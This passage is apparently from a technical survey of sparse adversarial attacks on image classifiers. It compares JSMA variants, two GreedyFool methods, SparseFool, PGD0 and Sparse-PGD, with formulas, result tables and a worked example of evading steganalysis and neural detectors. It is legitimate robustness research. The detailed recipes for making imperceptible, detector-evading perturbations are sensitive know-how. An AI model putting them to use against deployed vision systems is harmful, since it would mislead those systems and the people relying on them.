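A typical MNIST attack takes 16 steps and scores about five million pairs in total. For the ImageNet photograph, storing the scores from just one step would take 45 gigabytes at four bytes per score.

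Carlini and Wagner couldn't run JSMA on an ImageNet classifier with 299 by 299 pixel inputs. When they removed the pair search, the attack succeeded far less often, so they recorded both the logit and the probability versions as failing on every image. With the identity, the probability version could have replaced the pair search by taking the two largest derivatives. This needs only one pass through the inputs.

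Computing the full Jacobian for 1,000 classes takes 1,000 backward passes, but the saliency score uses only a and b. One backward pass from the target's logit gives a for every pixel, and another from the sum of the other logits gives b. *FastJSMA* (2025) splits the calculation in a similar way, into one gradient that raises the target class and one that suppresses the others, and adds a threshold on the saliency scores. It reports success rates comparable to JSMA's in 2.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. It also runs on ImageNet, where JSMA runs out of memory.

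### Logits or probabilities

Carlini and Wagner named the two versions JSMA-Z, which uses logits, and JSMA-F, which uses probabilities. They compared both with their own ℓ0 attack, which starts by changing the whole image and then removes the least useful pixels from the change one by one. None of the attacks had a distortion limit. The table gives the average number of pixels changed on MNIST.

| Attack | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
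|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA-Z | 20 | 56 | 180 |
| JSMA-F | 17 | 45 | 100 |
| Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |

JSMA-Z failed on 2% of the hardest targets, and every other entry shows a 100% success rate. For a random target, their own attack needed about a third as many pixels as either version of JSMA, but it ran two to ten times slower than their optimised JSMA. The greedy search therefore finds sets of pixels that work but are much larger than necessary.

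The evidence is mixed on whether the attack works better with probabilities or logits. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, using probabilities required changing fewer pixels on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 a random target took 110 changes with probabilities and 58 with logits. Wiyatno and Xu found a large advantage for probabilities on both datasets. For the easiest target, their attack changed an average of 17.9 pixels with probabilities and 52.0 with logits on MNIST, and 15.5 and 42.2 on CIFAR-10. Their MNIST result for probabilities agrees with Carlini and Wagner's, but their result for logits is more than twice as high.

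### Removing the fixed target

Wiyatno and Xu's non-targeted version of JSMA looks for any wrong label in a single attack, whereas running JSMA on every wrong digit takes nine. It lowers the true class's probability instead of raising a chosen target's. It applies the lowering map to the true class but increases the values of the pixels that the map selects.

Their Maximal JSMA also doesn't require deciding in advance whether to brighten or darken pixels. At each step it scores every pair of pixels for every class, without the sign conditions, and picks the combination with the largest value of −ab. It then changes the pixels in the direction that raises the output for a wrong class or lowers it for the true one. On MNIST it succeeded every time and changed 14.9 pixels on average. Using smaller steps of 0.1 and limiting each pixel's total change to 0.5 raised the average to 31.5 pixels but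 reduced the ℓ2 size of the change from 3.04 to 1.71.

It is unclear how much Maximal JSMA improves on the original. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* reports 34.8 pixels changed for JSMA with the easiest target, 17.6 for the non-targeted version and 14.9 for Maximal JSMA, which suggests that removing the target halves the number of changes. But the 2018 paper found that JSMA with the easiest target needed about as many pixels as Maximal JSMA, and Carlini and Wagner's figure of 17 supports this. In the 2018 comparison of logits and probabilities, Maximal JSMA changed fewer pixels than JSMA on MNIST (14.1 against 17.9) but more values on CIFAR-10 (19.1 against 15.5). The non-targeted version more clearly reduces the number of attacks needed, from nine to one.

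### Weighting the classes and counting the room left

Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, addressed the equal weighting of classes. Suppose a classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 and all the others zero, and the attacker wants the second class. Only the first class stands in the way, but logit JSMA gives every other class the same weight. Weighted JSMA multiplies each class's derivative by its probability:

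b_i = Σ_{k≠t} F_k · ∂Z_k/∂x_i

Taylor JSMA also multiplies both a and b by 1 − x_i, the amount by which the pixel can still be brightened. This corrects the problem described earlier, in which a steep gradient makes the attack choose a pixel that is already nearly white. A single pixel's score is multiplied by (1 − x_i)², because both parts of the product contain the factor.

The following results are for targeted attacks of at most 56 steps on correctly classified test images. For CIFAR-10, each colour channel counts separately.

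| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST values changed | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 values changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.3% | 44.6 | 84.9% | 46.1 |
| Weighted JSMA | 97.0% | 38.1 | 95.0% | 38.8 |
| Taylor JSMA | 98.7% | 35.5 | 97.0% | 37.5 |

JSMA's 87.3% success rate is well below the 97.10% in the original experiment, although both experiments used LeNet networks on MNIST. Combey and colleagues attribute the difference to their better-trained network, which had 99.98% accuracy on the training images. This explanation is supported by their attacks on a second, less accurate network, where JSMA reached 96.7% and the two new versions exceeded 99.5%.

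Weighting accounts for most of the improvement in the table, but using probabilities throughout might have achieved much of the same gain. Combey and colleagues tested non-targeted versions on a traffic-sign classifier, changing 1% of the values. With logits, weighting raised the success rate from 65.9% to 75.4%. With probabilities, the unweighted attack already reached 75.3%, and weighting added less than two percentage points. This is expected because the softmax derivative already weights each class by its probability.

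That classifier was a substitute for another model that returned only labels. When it changed 5% of the values, the Taylor version with probabilities fooled the substitute every time and the original model 77.2% of the time. An attacker without access to a model's gradients can therefore still use JSMA through a substitute, though with less success.

The non-targeted Taylor attack, using the gradients of a traffic-sign classifier, succeeded on 96.9% of 1,000 images, changed 15.9 values on average and took 11 minutes in total. The ℓ0 attack of Carlini and Wagner succeeded on 97.8% and changed 13.6 values, but took about three days. Part of the remaining gap may arise because the ℓ0 attack discards pixels that turn out to be unnecessary, while the Taylor attack, like the original JSMA, keeps every pixel it has changed. Neither attack accounts for how noticeable a change would be at a particular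 place in the image.

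## GreedyFool: choosing pixels that are influential and hard to notice

GreedyFool, a white-box attack that Dong and colleagues published in 2020, addresses both problems in two stages. The first stage adds pixels to the set to be changed, using a distortion map that scores each pixel by how noticeable a change there would be, so that it can avoid conspicuous changes. The second stage removes pixels that turn out to be unnecessary. An unrelated attack from the same year is also called GreedyFool, but it needs only the classifier's output scores.

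### Stage one: adding pixels

The attack tries to lower the loss

L(x) = max( m(x), −κ )

where m is the margin and κ is a confidence setting, normally zero. Each iteration runs as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current altered image.
2. Multiply each pixel's gradient by a weight p, which is low where a change would be noticeable.
3. Choose the k unused pixels for which this product is largest in size.
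4. Change every pixel chosen so far, old and new, by an amount proportional to its gradient. No pixel may end up more than ε from its original value.
5. Stop if the label is wrong. Otherwise return to step 1.

The limit ε is in brightness levels from 0 to 255, so ε = 255 allows any change. If ρ is a pixel's distortion score, its weight is

p = 1 if ρ ≤ τ₂

p = (τ₁ − ρ)/(τ₁ − τ₂) if τ₂ < ρ < τ₁

p = 0 if ρ ≥ τ₁

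By default, τ₂ is the 25th percentile of the image's own distortion scores and τ₁ is the 70th. The 25% of pixels where changes are hardest to notice get full weight, and the 30% where changes are most noticeable are excluded, however strongly they influence the classifier. The weight affects only which pixels are chosen, because step 4 uses the unweighted gradient.

With ε of 128 or more, the attack adds one pixel per iteration. With a smaller ε, it adds one pixel in the first iteration, two in the second and so on, so it has chosen 210 pixels after 20 iterations.

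The paper prints the update in step 4 as

x_new = Clip( x_old + α · (g·M)/|g·M| )

Here M is 1 for chosen pixels and 0 for the rest, and the step size α is half of ε. The plus sign must be a mistake, because the gradient points in the direction that raises the loss and the attack succeeds only if the loss falls. The update has to subtract this term instead. The targeted version needs the same correction because its loss must also fall. In the main untargeted experiments, GreedyFool eventually fooled the classifier on every image, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

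The paper also doesn't define the bars around g·M. A reviewer of the paper by Dong and colleagues assumed they mean the ℓ1 norm. Dividing by the largest absolute entry fits the rest of the method better, because α is then the largest change to any pixel in one step.

GreedyFool recomputes its gradient after every step, as JSMA does, so its ranking stays current. It also keeps adjusting pixels it chose earlier, which JSMA doesn't do. But it ranks pixels by gradient alone and ignores how much further each one can change, so it can still pick a nearly white pixel that it needs to brighten. Such a pixel barely changes, and the second stage then tries to remove it first.

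### Stage two: removing pixels

Let r be the change that stage one produced. The second stage repeats these steps:

1. Find the pixel with the smallest change, leaving out any that the attack has already marked as necessary.
2. Restore it to its original value, which leaves a change r′ to the other pixels.
3. Rescale r′ so that its largest entry is 1, 2, 3 and so on up to ε, and query the classifier on each of these images.
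4. If any of them still fools the classifier, keep the one with the smallest scale and continue from there. If none does, put the pixel back and mark it as necessary.

The stage ends when every remaining pixel is necessary. With ε = 10, each test takes ten queries, which the attacker can run as one batch.

The procedure treats the pixels with the smallest changes as the least important, which is only roughly true because a pixel's contribution to the fall in the margin is its change times its gradient. A pixel changed by 2 levels with a gradient of 0.5 contributes twice as much as one changed by 5 levels with a gradient of 0.1. The test in step 4 prevents the attack from losing a pixel it needs, but the order of the tests can still affect how many pixels remain.

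### A run by hand

Suppose a linear classifier has a margin of 4.5 on a grey image. The limit ε is 10 levels, so α is 5, and the attack adds one pixel at a time. The distortion thresholds are τ₂ = 0.2 and τ₁ = 0.6. Four pixels influence the margin, and each can change by 10 levels in either direction.

| Pixel | Margin gradient per level | Distortion ρ | Weight p | Score for ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
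| 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| 4 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.10 |

Pixel 1 has the steepest gradient, but a change there would be too noticeable, so the attack never uses it. Stage one takes three iterations.

| Iteration | Pixel added | Change to pixel 2 | Change to pixel 3 | Change to pixel 4 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +5 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
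| 2 | 3 | +10 | −4 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 4 | +10 | −8 | +1.67 | −0.59 |

In the first iteration, pixel 2 gets 5 levels brighter, which lowers the margin by 5 × 0.30 = 1.5. With the plus sign as printed, pixel 2 would get 5 levels darker and the margin would rise to 6.0. In the second iteration, pixel 2 reaches its limit. Pixel 3 moves by 5 × 0.24/0.30 = 4 levels, because its gradient is four-fifths as steep as pixel 2's.

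Stage two first restores pixel 4, which has the smallest change. The remaining change has the proportions +10 to −8. At a scale of 9 the margin is 0.07 and the label is still correct, but at a scale of 10 the margin is −0.42 and the classifier errs, so the attack leaves pixel 4 restored. Restoring pixel 3 as well fails because changing pixel 2 alone can't lower the margin below 1.5. Restoring pixel 2 instead also fails because changing pixel 3 alone leaves the margin at 2.1. The attack ends with only pixels 2 and 3 changed.

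Pixel 4 was unnecessary because stage one added it when pixel 3 was only partway to its limit. Stage one can therefore choose too many pixels even when the classifier is linear and the gradient ranking is exactly right.

### Learning the distortion map

The distortion map comes from a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator takes an image x and outputs a score ρ between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Training then adds random noise n, of up to 8 levels in either direction, in proportion to 1 − ρ:

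x′ = Clip( x + (1 − ρ)·n )

A pixel with a score near 1 stays almost as it was, while a pixel with a score near 0 gets the full noise. The second network, the discriminator D, outputs the probability that an image is unaltered. It trains on the original x, on x′ and on a third image x″ that has the full noise everywhere, by minimising

L_D = −[ 2 log D(x) + log(1 − D(x′)) + log(1 − D(x″)) ]

The generator minimises

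L_G = −log D(x′) + λ|ρ|

The first term rewards the generator for noise that the discriminator can't detect. On its own, this term would favour a score of 1 for every pixel, because the image would then have no noise. The second term penalises high scores, so the generator has to allow some noise and does best to put it where the discriminator won't detect it. Dong and colleagues set λ to 0.00001. If |ρ| is the sum of the scores over an image of 299 by 299 pixels, the penalty is at most 0.9, which is similar in size to the first term's value of 0.69 when the discriminator can only guess.

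The target classifier is not used in this training, so the map depends only on the image. In their supplement, Dong and colleagues observe that the map concentrates on textures and foreground objects, not smooth backgrounds. They also write that using the map directly would confine the attack to the few regions with large values. Both remarks fit 1 − ρ better than ρ, because in the formulas a large ρ marks a place to avoid.

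The map is trained with faint noise, but at ε = 255 the attack can turn a pixel from black to white. A texture that hides a change of 8 levels may not hide a change of 200, so the map should be most useful when ε is small.

A reviewer objected that the attacker has to train a generator on the same dataset as the images under attack, which takes extra computation and requires knowledge of the training data. Dong and colleagues responded by using a generator trained on ImageNet to make maps for resized CIFAR-10 images. With this generator, GreedyFool changed almost no extra pixels, averaging 6.01 compared with 5.98 for the generator trained on CIFAR-10, and the median was 4 in both cases. But the comparison doesn't measure how visible the changes were, and the map is meant to make them hard to see.

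### The hand-made alternative

The σ-map, from Croce and Hein's *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, needs no training. For each colour channel of a pixel, it takes the standard deviation over the pixel and its left and right neighbours, then does the same with the neighbours above and below. The score is the square root of the smaller value:

σ = √min( σ_horizontal, σ_vertical )

Using the smaller value protects clean vertical and horizontal edges, where a single odd pixel would be easy to spot. Suppose a channel has the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 from left to right and 0.5 throughout from top to bottom. Then σ_horizontal is 0.245, σ_vertical is 0 and σ is 0, so the attack can't change the pixel. If the values from top to bottom are instead 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, σ rises to 0.29.

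The map also limits the change itself. In a colour image, the new value of channel c must be

x_c · (1 + λσ_c), with λ between −κ and κ

All three channels share the same λ, so the pixel becomes brighter or darker but roughly keeps its colour. With κ = 0.4, the channel in the second example can change by at most 0.4 × 0.29 × 0.5 ≈ 0.06. (This κ is separate from GreedyFool's confidence setting.) A black pixel can't change, because the formula multiplies the pixel's value, which is zero.

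The σ-map therefore sets a hard limit on how much each pixel can change, whereas GreedyFool's map affects only which pixels the attack chooses. Dong and colleagues criticise the σ-map for using only three pixels in each direction. In backgrounds that are smooth but not perfectly uniform, the σ-map has small non-zero values and so permits changes that people would notice.

### Detecting the changes by machine

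Dong and colleagues judged visibility mainly by whether detectors could spot the attacks. The first detector comes from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to detect attacks, because both hidden messages and attacks disturb the usual relations between neighbouring pixels.

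Their detector uses features called the Spatial Rich Model (SRM). The SRM predicts each pixel from its neighbours in 45 different ways, rounds the prediction errors to a few values, and counts how often each combination of errors occurs in four neighbouring pixels. The counts give 34,671 features for each image, which a collection of simple linear classifiers uses to separate clean images from attacked ones. Liu and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack and averaged its accuracy on clean and on attacked images, so guessing gives 50%. Against Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, which makes faint changes to many pixels, the accuracy was 88% on clean images and 91% on attacked ones.

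A reviewer pointed out that Dong and colleagues had shown that having a distortion map helps, but not that learning one does. In response, they replaced GreedyFool's learned map with the σ-map and ran the attack on ImageNet with ε = 10.

| Map used by GreedyFool | Median pixels changed | Steganalysis detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learned map | 222.5 | 54.00% |
| σ-map | 301.5 | 57.20% |

The learned map did better on both measures, but the difference in detection is small. Dong and colleagues trained each detector on 10,000 images and tested it on 2,000. At that test size, each detection rate has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so the gap of 3.2 points is only about twice the standard error of the difference. The attack with the learned map also changed fewer pixels, which by itself may make detection harder. The test is therefore better evidence that the learned map reduces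 the number of changed pixels than that it chooses pixels where changes are harder to detect.

The second detector was SRNet, a neural network designed to find faint noise. The following results are for untargeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier.

| Attack | Limit ε | Pixels changed | Steganalysis | Neural detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 255 | 81 | 74.36% | 97.66% |
| GreedyFool | 255 | 27 | 61.54% | 94.02% |
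| SparseFool | 10 | 642 | 73.58% | 86.79% |
| GreedyFool | 10 | 222.5 | 54.00% | 67.90% |
| GreedyFool | 5 | 472 | 54.32% | 59.78% |
| GreedyFool | 2.5 | 1,121 | 57.24% | 50.00% |

GreedyFool was harder to detect than SparseFool at the same limit. When large changes were allowed (ε = 255), the steganalysis detector, SRM, was right about GreedyFool 62% of the time, compared with 94% for the neural detector. Dong and colleagues explain that SRM targets small changes spread over many pixels, so it misses large changes to just a few pixels. They note that SparseFool's changes at this limit can be obvious to a person even though SRM's detection rate is only 74%. A low steganalysis detection rate is therefore poor evidence that people wouldn't notice the changes.

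The neural detector, SRNet, may have scored 50% at ε = 2.5 because its training failed, rather than because the images were indistinguishable. The steganalysis detector still did better than chance on the same attack, so the altered images contained a detectable trace. SRNet had trouble learning to recognise faint changes, and for the smaller limits Dong and colleagues had to start from a network already trained on SparseFool's largest changes.

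In the same experiment, the steganalysis detectors found dense attacks more easily. They detected Carlini and Wagner's attack 99.52% of the time after 25 steps per search round, and 94.80% after 100 steps. The conference's summary of the reviews of Dong and colleagues' paper included the objection that limiting the number of steps weakened these rival attacks. The lower detection rate at 100 steps supports the objection, since a longer run might have been even harder to detect.

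### How many pixels the attack needs

Dong and colleagues attacked an Inception-v3 classifier on 5,000 ImageNet validation images of 299 by 299 pixels. On CIFAR-10, they attacked a Network in Network classifier, an early convolutional design, using all 10,000 test images. GreedyFool and SparseFool ran until the predicted label changed, and both succeeded on every image. The table gives the median number of changed pixels.

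| Limit ε | ImageNet, GreedyFool | ImageNet, SparseFool | CIFAR-10, GreedyFool | CIFAR-10, SparseFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 255 | 27 | 80.5 | 4 | 13 |
| 100 | 41 | 94 | 8 | 14 |
| 10 | 222.5 | 615 | 34 | 128 |

JSMA also needed a median of 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 at full range. GreedyFool's 27 pixels are 0.03% of the ImageNet image. Its mean is higher, at 62 pixels, because some images need far more changes than most.

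The advantage over JSMA depends on how researchers run JSMA. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, JSMA changed a median of 47 pixels on CIFAR-10, also against a Network in Network. SparseFool's median was 12 there and 13 here, so the networks probably don't explain the difference in JSMA's results. The cause may be that the two papers used JSMA code from different libraries.

PGD₀, an adaptation of projected gradient descent to a fixed pixel budget, came closer to GreedyFool's results. With 50 pixels at full range on ImageNet, GreedyFool fooled the classifier on 67.24% of images and PGD₀ on 61.11%. With 200 pixels, the rates were 94.60% and 92.61%. With a single pixel on CIFAR-10, PGD₀ had the higher rate, 15.22% compared with GreedyFool's 12.41%.

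At smaller limits, Dong and colleagues originally compared GreedyFool only with σ-PGD₀, the version of PGD₀ restricted by the σ-map. A reviewer argued that this was unfair because the σ-map holds each change well below the nominal limit. In the supplement, they therefore added a version of PGD₀ with the same simple limit as GreedyFool. The following success rates are for ImageNet with ε = 10.

| Attack | 50 pixels | 200 pixels | 1,000 pixels |
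|---|---|---|---|
| σ-PGD₀ | 5.71% | 13.75% | 28.43% |
| PGD₀ with a simple limit | 22.77% | 41.05% | 68.69% |
| GreedyFool | 21.13% | 47.20% | 85.57% |
| GreedyFool without its map | 26.75% | 55.76% | 91.01% |

The reviewer's correction cuts GreedyFool's lead over PGD₀ at 200 pixels from 33 percentage points to 6. At 50 pixels, GreedyFool is slightly behind when it uses the distortion map. Without the map it stays ahead at every budget, so the search itself works better than PGD₀.

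The same reviewer asked why the paper left out CornerSearch, Croce and Hein's score-based attack, which changed a median of 2 pixels on CIFAR-10 in Croce and Hein's tests, half of GreedyFool's 4. Dong and colleagues replied that CornerSearch is a black-box method and much slower, but the reviewer still thought it belonged in the comparison. CornerSearch needs fewer pixels without using gradients, which shows that GreedyFool's sets are not minimal. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) supports this with a white-box attack, counting colour values instead of pixels. With changes of at most about 12 levels, its attack altered 72 values on CIFAR-10 and 387 on ImageNet, compared with 116 and 1,128 for GreedyFool. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) groups GreedyFool with JSMA as a greedy saliency method, and recommends following such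 gradient rankings only loosely when adding pixels.

GreedyFool was fast on small images, taking 0.11 seconds per CIFAR-10 image compared with 1.19 for JSMA. On ImageNet it took 5.3 seconds, faster than SparseFool's 8.4 but slower than PGD₀'s 3.2.

### What each part contributes

Dong and colleagues also switched off parts of the attack, again on ImageNet with ε = 10.

| Parts in use | Mean pixels | Median pixels | Neural detector |
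|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one | 537 | 188 | 75.65% |
| Both stages | 427 | 161 | 75.35% |
| Stage one with the map | 607 | 243.5 | 68.50% |
| Both stages with the map | 552 | 222.5 | 67.90% |

The second stage removes about a fifth of the changed pixels without the map and about a tenth with it, and barely affects detection. The map raises the median number of changed pixels from 161 to 222.5 but lowers the detector's accuracy by more than seven points. At full range, where the attack can change each pixel much more, the map raises the median only from 25 to 27.

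GreedyFool changes pixels in proportion to their gradients, whereas many dense attacks use only the gradients' signs and change every value by the same amount. When Dong and colleagues used only the signs in stage one, the mean number of pixels changed rose from 537 to 1,149. They suggest that the exact direction hardly matters in a dense attack because it adds up tiny effects from so many values, but that a sparse attack changes too few values to work this way.

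The result is surprising because, for a linear classifier, moving every chosen pixel by the full step lowers the margin at least as much as moving some of them by less. The classifier must therefore have been far from linear over changes of only 10 levels, so ranking pixels by gradient may be unreliable for much larger changes. A reviewer added that other sparse attacks don't rely on signs either, since PGD₀ already keeps the relative sizes of the gradients.

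### Targeted attacks and transfer to other models

SparseFool can't target a chosen class, so the targeted tests compared GreedyFool only with PGD₀. The table gives success rates when pixel values can change across their full range.

| Images | Pixel budget | GreedyFool | PGD₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32.91% | 30.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 98.21% | 96.50% |
| ImageNet | 200 | 15.52% | 5.56% |
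| ImageNet | 1,000 | 84.86% | 64.20% |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 98.00% | 93.10% |

GreedyFool's lead is small on CIFAR-10 and large on ImageNet. On ImageNet, untargeted attacks that changed 200 pixels succeeded on 94.60% of images. Targeted attacks need far more pixels, and are even harder when the changes must be faint. With ε = 10 and 1,000 pixels, GreedyFool reached the target class only 8.20% of the time.

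An attack transfers if images made to fool one model also fool another. GreedyFool has a confidence setting, κ, to improve transfer. The attack stops as soon as the label changes if κ = 0, but with a larger κ it continues until the wrong class leads by more than κ. The larger lead gives the image a better chance of fooling a model with slightly different logits. Stage two would remove pixels until the lead was small again, so the transfer tests used only stage one. Dong and colleagues' published code has a separate script for transfer, and κ has no effect in the ordinary script.

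The following images came from attacks on a DenseNet-161 classifier at full range.

| Attack | Median pixels | Fooled ResNet-50 | Fooled VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 111 | 15.67% | 26.00% |
| GreedyFool, κ = 0 | 32 | 17.00% | 23.33% |
| GreedyFool, κ = 3 | 65.5 | 24.67% | 35.67% |
| GreedyFool, κ = 6 | 97 | 32.33% | 48.00% |

At κ = 0 the two attacks transfer about equally well, but GreedyFool changes less than a third as many pixels. At κ = 6 it still changes fewer pixels and transfers about twice as well. Every rate in these tests is a multiple of a third of a percentage point, which suggests that the tests used 300 images. With that many images, the small differences in transfer at κ = 0 could easily be due to chance, but the gains at κ = 6 are too large to explain that way.

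Transfer from VGG-16 was weaker. With κ = 6, images made on it fooled DenseNet-161 20.00% of the time and ResNet-50 21.00% of the time. These tests also partly address a reviewer's objection that the paper attacked only one network per dataset. At κ = 0, GreedyFool needed a median of 15.5 to 32 pixels on the three source networks, compared with 66.5 to 111 for SparseFool. Later papers on transferable sparse attacks have used GreedyFool as a baseline, from *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack* (2021) to *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026).

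### The other GreedyFool

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) also named their score-based attack GreedyFool, but it shares no method or authors with the first. They published a journal version in 2022. Their attack also weighs a pixel's influence against its visibility, but it measures influence by querying the classifier and visibility with a formula based on human eyesight.

The formula combines four findings about vision:

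- The eye needs a larger change in brightness to notice it on some backgrounds than on others. The threshold is 20 levels on black, 3 on mid-grey and 6 on white.
- Perceived strength doesn't grow in direct proportion to physical strength.
- Texture hides changes better than smooth areas do.
- People are most sensitive to green and least sensitive to blue.

The visibility of a change is then

V = Σ over changed pixels and channels of w_c · S_c / T_c

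S_c is the perceived strength of the change in channel c and is based on the first two findings. T_c measures local texture as the standard deviation of channel c in the surrounding 3 by 3 block of pixels. The weights w_c are 0.299 for red, 0.587 for green and 0.114 for blue. Doubling the local texture halves the visibility, and a change in green counts about five times as much as the same change in blue.

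For an untargeted attack, each possible one-pixel change gets a priority:

priority = (fall in the true class's probability) / V

The attack uses differential evolution, a method that improves candidates by mixing them, to search for high-priority changes. Each candidate consists of a pixel's two coordinates and its three colour values. The search starts with 200 random candidates. To create a new one, it picks three at random and adds half the difference between two of them to the third. The new candidate replaces its parent if its priority is higher. After 60 generations and 12,000 candidates, the attack applies the highest-priority changes.

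It has no pixel budget and succeeded on all 1,000 test images in both untargeted and targeted form. It is much slower than the white-box attack, taking about 38 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 95 seconds per ImageNet image.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested how noticeable the changes were to people, using CIFAR-10 images and a DenseNet classifier. They compared their attack with two other score-based pixel attacks: the One-pixel attack, which ignores visibility, and the PSD attack, which accounts for the strength of a change and the texture around it. Each attack produced 150 images from 15 originals. Sixty participants saw original and altered images and had five seconds to rate each difference from 0 (no difference) to 10 (complete difference).

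The new attack had the lowest average rating in all ten classes, and the One-pixel attack had the highest in most of them. The One-pixel attack was designed to change very few pixels but produced the most noticeable results, so the number of changed pixels doesn't determine how noticeable the changes are. However, the study compares whole attacks, and the three also search differently, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from the visibility formula or from any of its four parts.

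The paper gives further examples in which the usual measures disagree with the formula. In one image the attack changed a single pixel by 210 levels, and the formula gave a visibility of 0.34. In another it changed a single pixel by 125 levels, and the visibility was 0.65. The ℓ0 size is 1 in both cases, and the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes are larger for the first change. The paper concludes that the formula is more reliable than these measures.

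The examples alone can't establish this, because they have no individual human ratings. The formula's scores also differ from the participants' averages in one class. For the example dog image, the PSD attack scores as less visible than the new attack (0.53 against 1.01), but participants found the new attack less noticeable on dog images overall.

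## Other searches for a small set of pixels

JSMA and GreedyFool build a pixel set by ranking pixels and adding the best ones. JSMA never removes a pixel from the set, and GreedyFool does so only after the label has changed, so neither can replace a poor early choice during the search. Other attacks consider all pixels at once, swap pixels in and out, or start from a heavily altered image and restore as much of it as they can. They also differ in whether they check that a candidate is an improvement before keeping it.

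### Searches that use gradients

SparseFool, which Modas and colleagues published in 2018, treats the decision boundary near the image as a plane. It first runs DeepFool, an older attack that makes a faint change to the whole image, to find a nearby point x_B on the boundary. The difference between the two classes' gradients at that point gives w, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. SparseFool then solves

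minimise ‖r‖₁ subject to w·(x + r − x_B) = 0 and 0 ≤ xᵢ + rᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

SparseFool picks the value with the largest entry in w and changes it by just enough to reach the plane. If that value reaches the end of its range first, SparseFool leaves it there and moves on to the value with the next largest entry.

The four-pixel linear classifier described earlier, with a margin of 0.9, shows how minimizing the ℓ1 size can lead SparseFool to change more pixels than necessary. SparseFool starts with pixel 1, which has the steepest gradient, and turns it white. This changes the pixel by 0.1 and lowers the margin by 0.4. It then darkens pixel 2 by 0.25, which removes the remaining 0.5. The total change is 0.35. Darkening pixel 2 alone would also remove the whole margin, but it would take a larger change of 0.45.

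Real decision boundaries are curved, so the altered image often doesn't cross them. SparseFool then fits a new plane starting from that image and repeats until the label changes. A setting λ moves the plane beyond the boundary, to the point x + λ(x_B − x). Larger values of λ reduce the number of rounds but change more pixels.

In the 2018 tests, SparseFool fooled four ImageNet classifiers on every image. It changed a median of 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels and took 5 to 10 seconds per image. As a control, Modas and colleagues set the same number of randomly chosen colour values to 0 or 255. This fooled the classifiers only 10% to 18% of the time.

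PGD₀, from *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, works with a fixed pixel budget. It takes a step on every pixel and then undoes most of it:

x_new = P_k( x_old + η · ∇L/‖∇L‖₁ )

The projection P_k clips each pixel to its allowed range, keeps the k pixels with the highest scores and restores the rest to their original values. If a pixel's original value is x, the step takes it to z and clipping returns it to z*, its score is

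φ = (z − x)² − (z − z*)²

summed over the colour channels. Suppose the step moves one grey pixel from 0.9 to 1.5 and another from 0.5 to 0.1. Clipping returns the first to 1.0, so it scores 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11, while the second scores 0.16. PGD₀ prefers the second pixel even though the first moved further, so the score takes account of how much room each pixel has.

PGD₀ accepts every new image, whether or not the loss has risen. Unchosen pixels also return to their original values after each step, so it is hard for a new pixel to enter the set, because it has to overtake a chosen one in a single step. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) describes PGD₀ as very likely to get trapped in a local maximum.

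The 2019 experiments ran PGD₀ for 20 steps from each of ten random starts. On MNIST, it was the strongest attack tested when it could change four or more pixels. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, where it could change up to 100 pixels, it succeeded on 39.3% of images, compared with 49.4% for SparseFool.

Zhong and Liu's own attack, Sparse-PGD, keeps information about the unchosen pixels from one step to the next. It writes the change as a product:

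r = p · M

Here p holds a colour change for every pixel in the image, and M is 1 for pixels in the set and 0 elsewhere. Each pixel also has a continuous score s, and the k pixels with the highest scores form the set. In each iteration the attack updates the colours and the scores:

p_new = Π( p + α · sign(g_p) )

s_new = s + β · g_s/‖g_s‖₂

For each pixel, g_s is the loss gradient times the pixel's current colour change p, summed over the channels and multiplied by the slope of the sigmoid function at s. (The sigmoid turns any score into a number between 0 and 1.) The score therefore rises when adding the pixel with its current colour change should raise the loss. These increases accumulate, so a pixel can enter the set after many small steps. If the set stays the same for three iterations and the classifier still predicts the correct label, the attack replaces all the scores with random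 ones.

Sparse-PGD has two versions, which differ in how they compute g_p. The projected version multiplies the loss gradient by M, so it updates the colours of only the chosen pixels. The unprojected version multiplies it by the sigmoid of s and updates every pixel's colour. Because the sigmoid is always positive and the colour update uses only the sign of g_p, low-scoring pixels move by the same full step as high-scoring ones. According to Zhong and Liu, the projected version is better at refining a promising set, while the unprojected one is better at exploring.

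In 2024 tests that allowed changes to 20 pixels, the projected and unprojected versions of Sparse-PGD both reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier to 0.0% robust accuracy, compared with 0.4% for PGD₀. On a classifier trained against ℓ2 attacks, robust accuracy fell to 6.3% with the projected version and 5.8% with the unprojected one, compared with 17.2% for PGD₀. However, Sparse-PGD also accepts every step, even when the gradient points the wrong way.

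σ-zero looks for the smallest successful change and needs no budget. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count of changed values with a smooth function:

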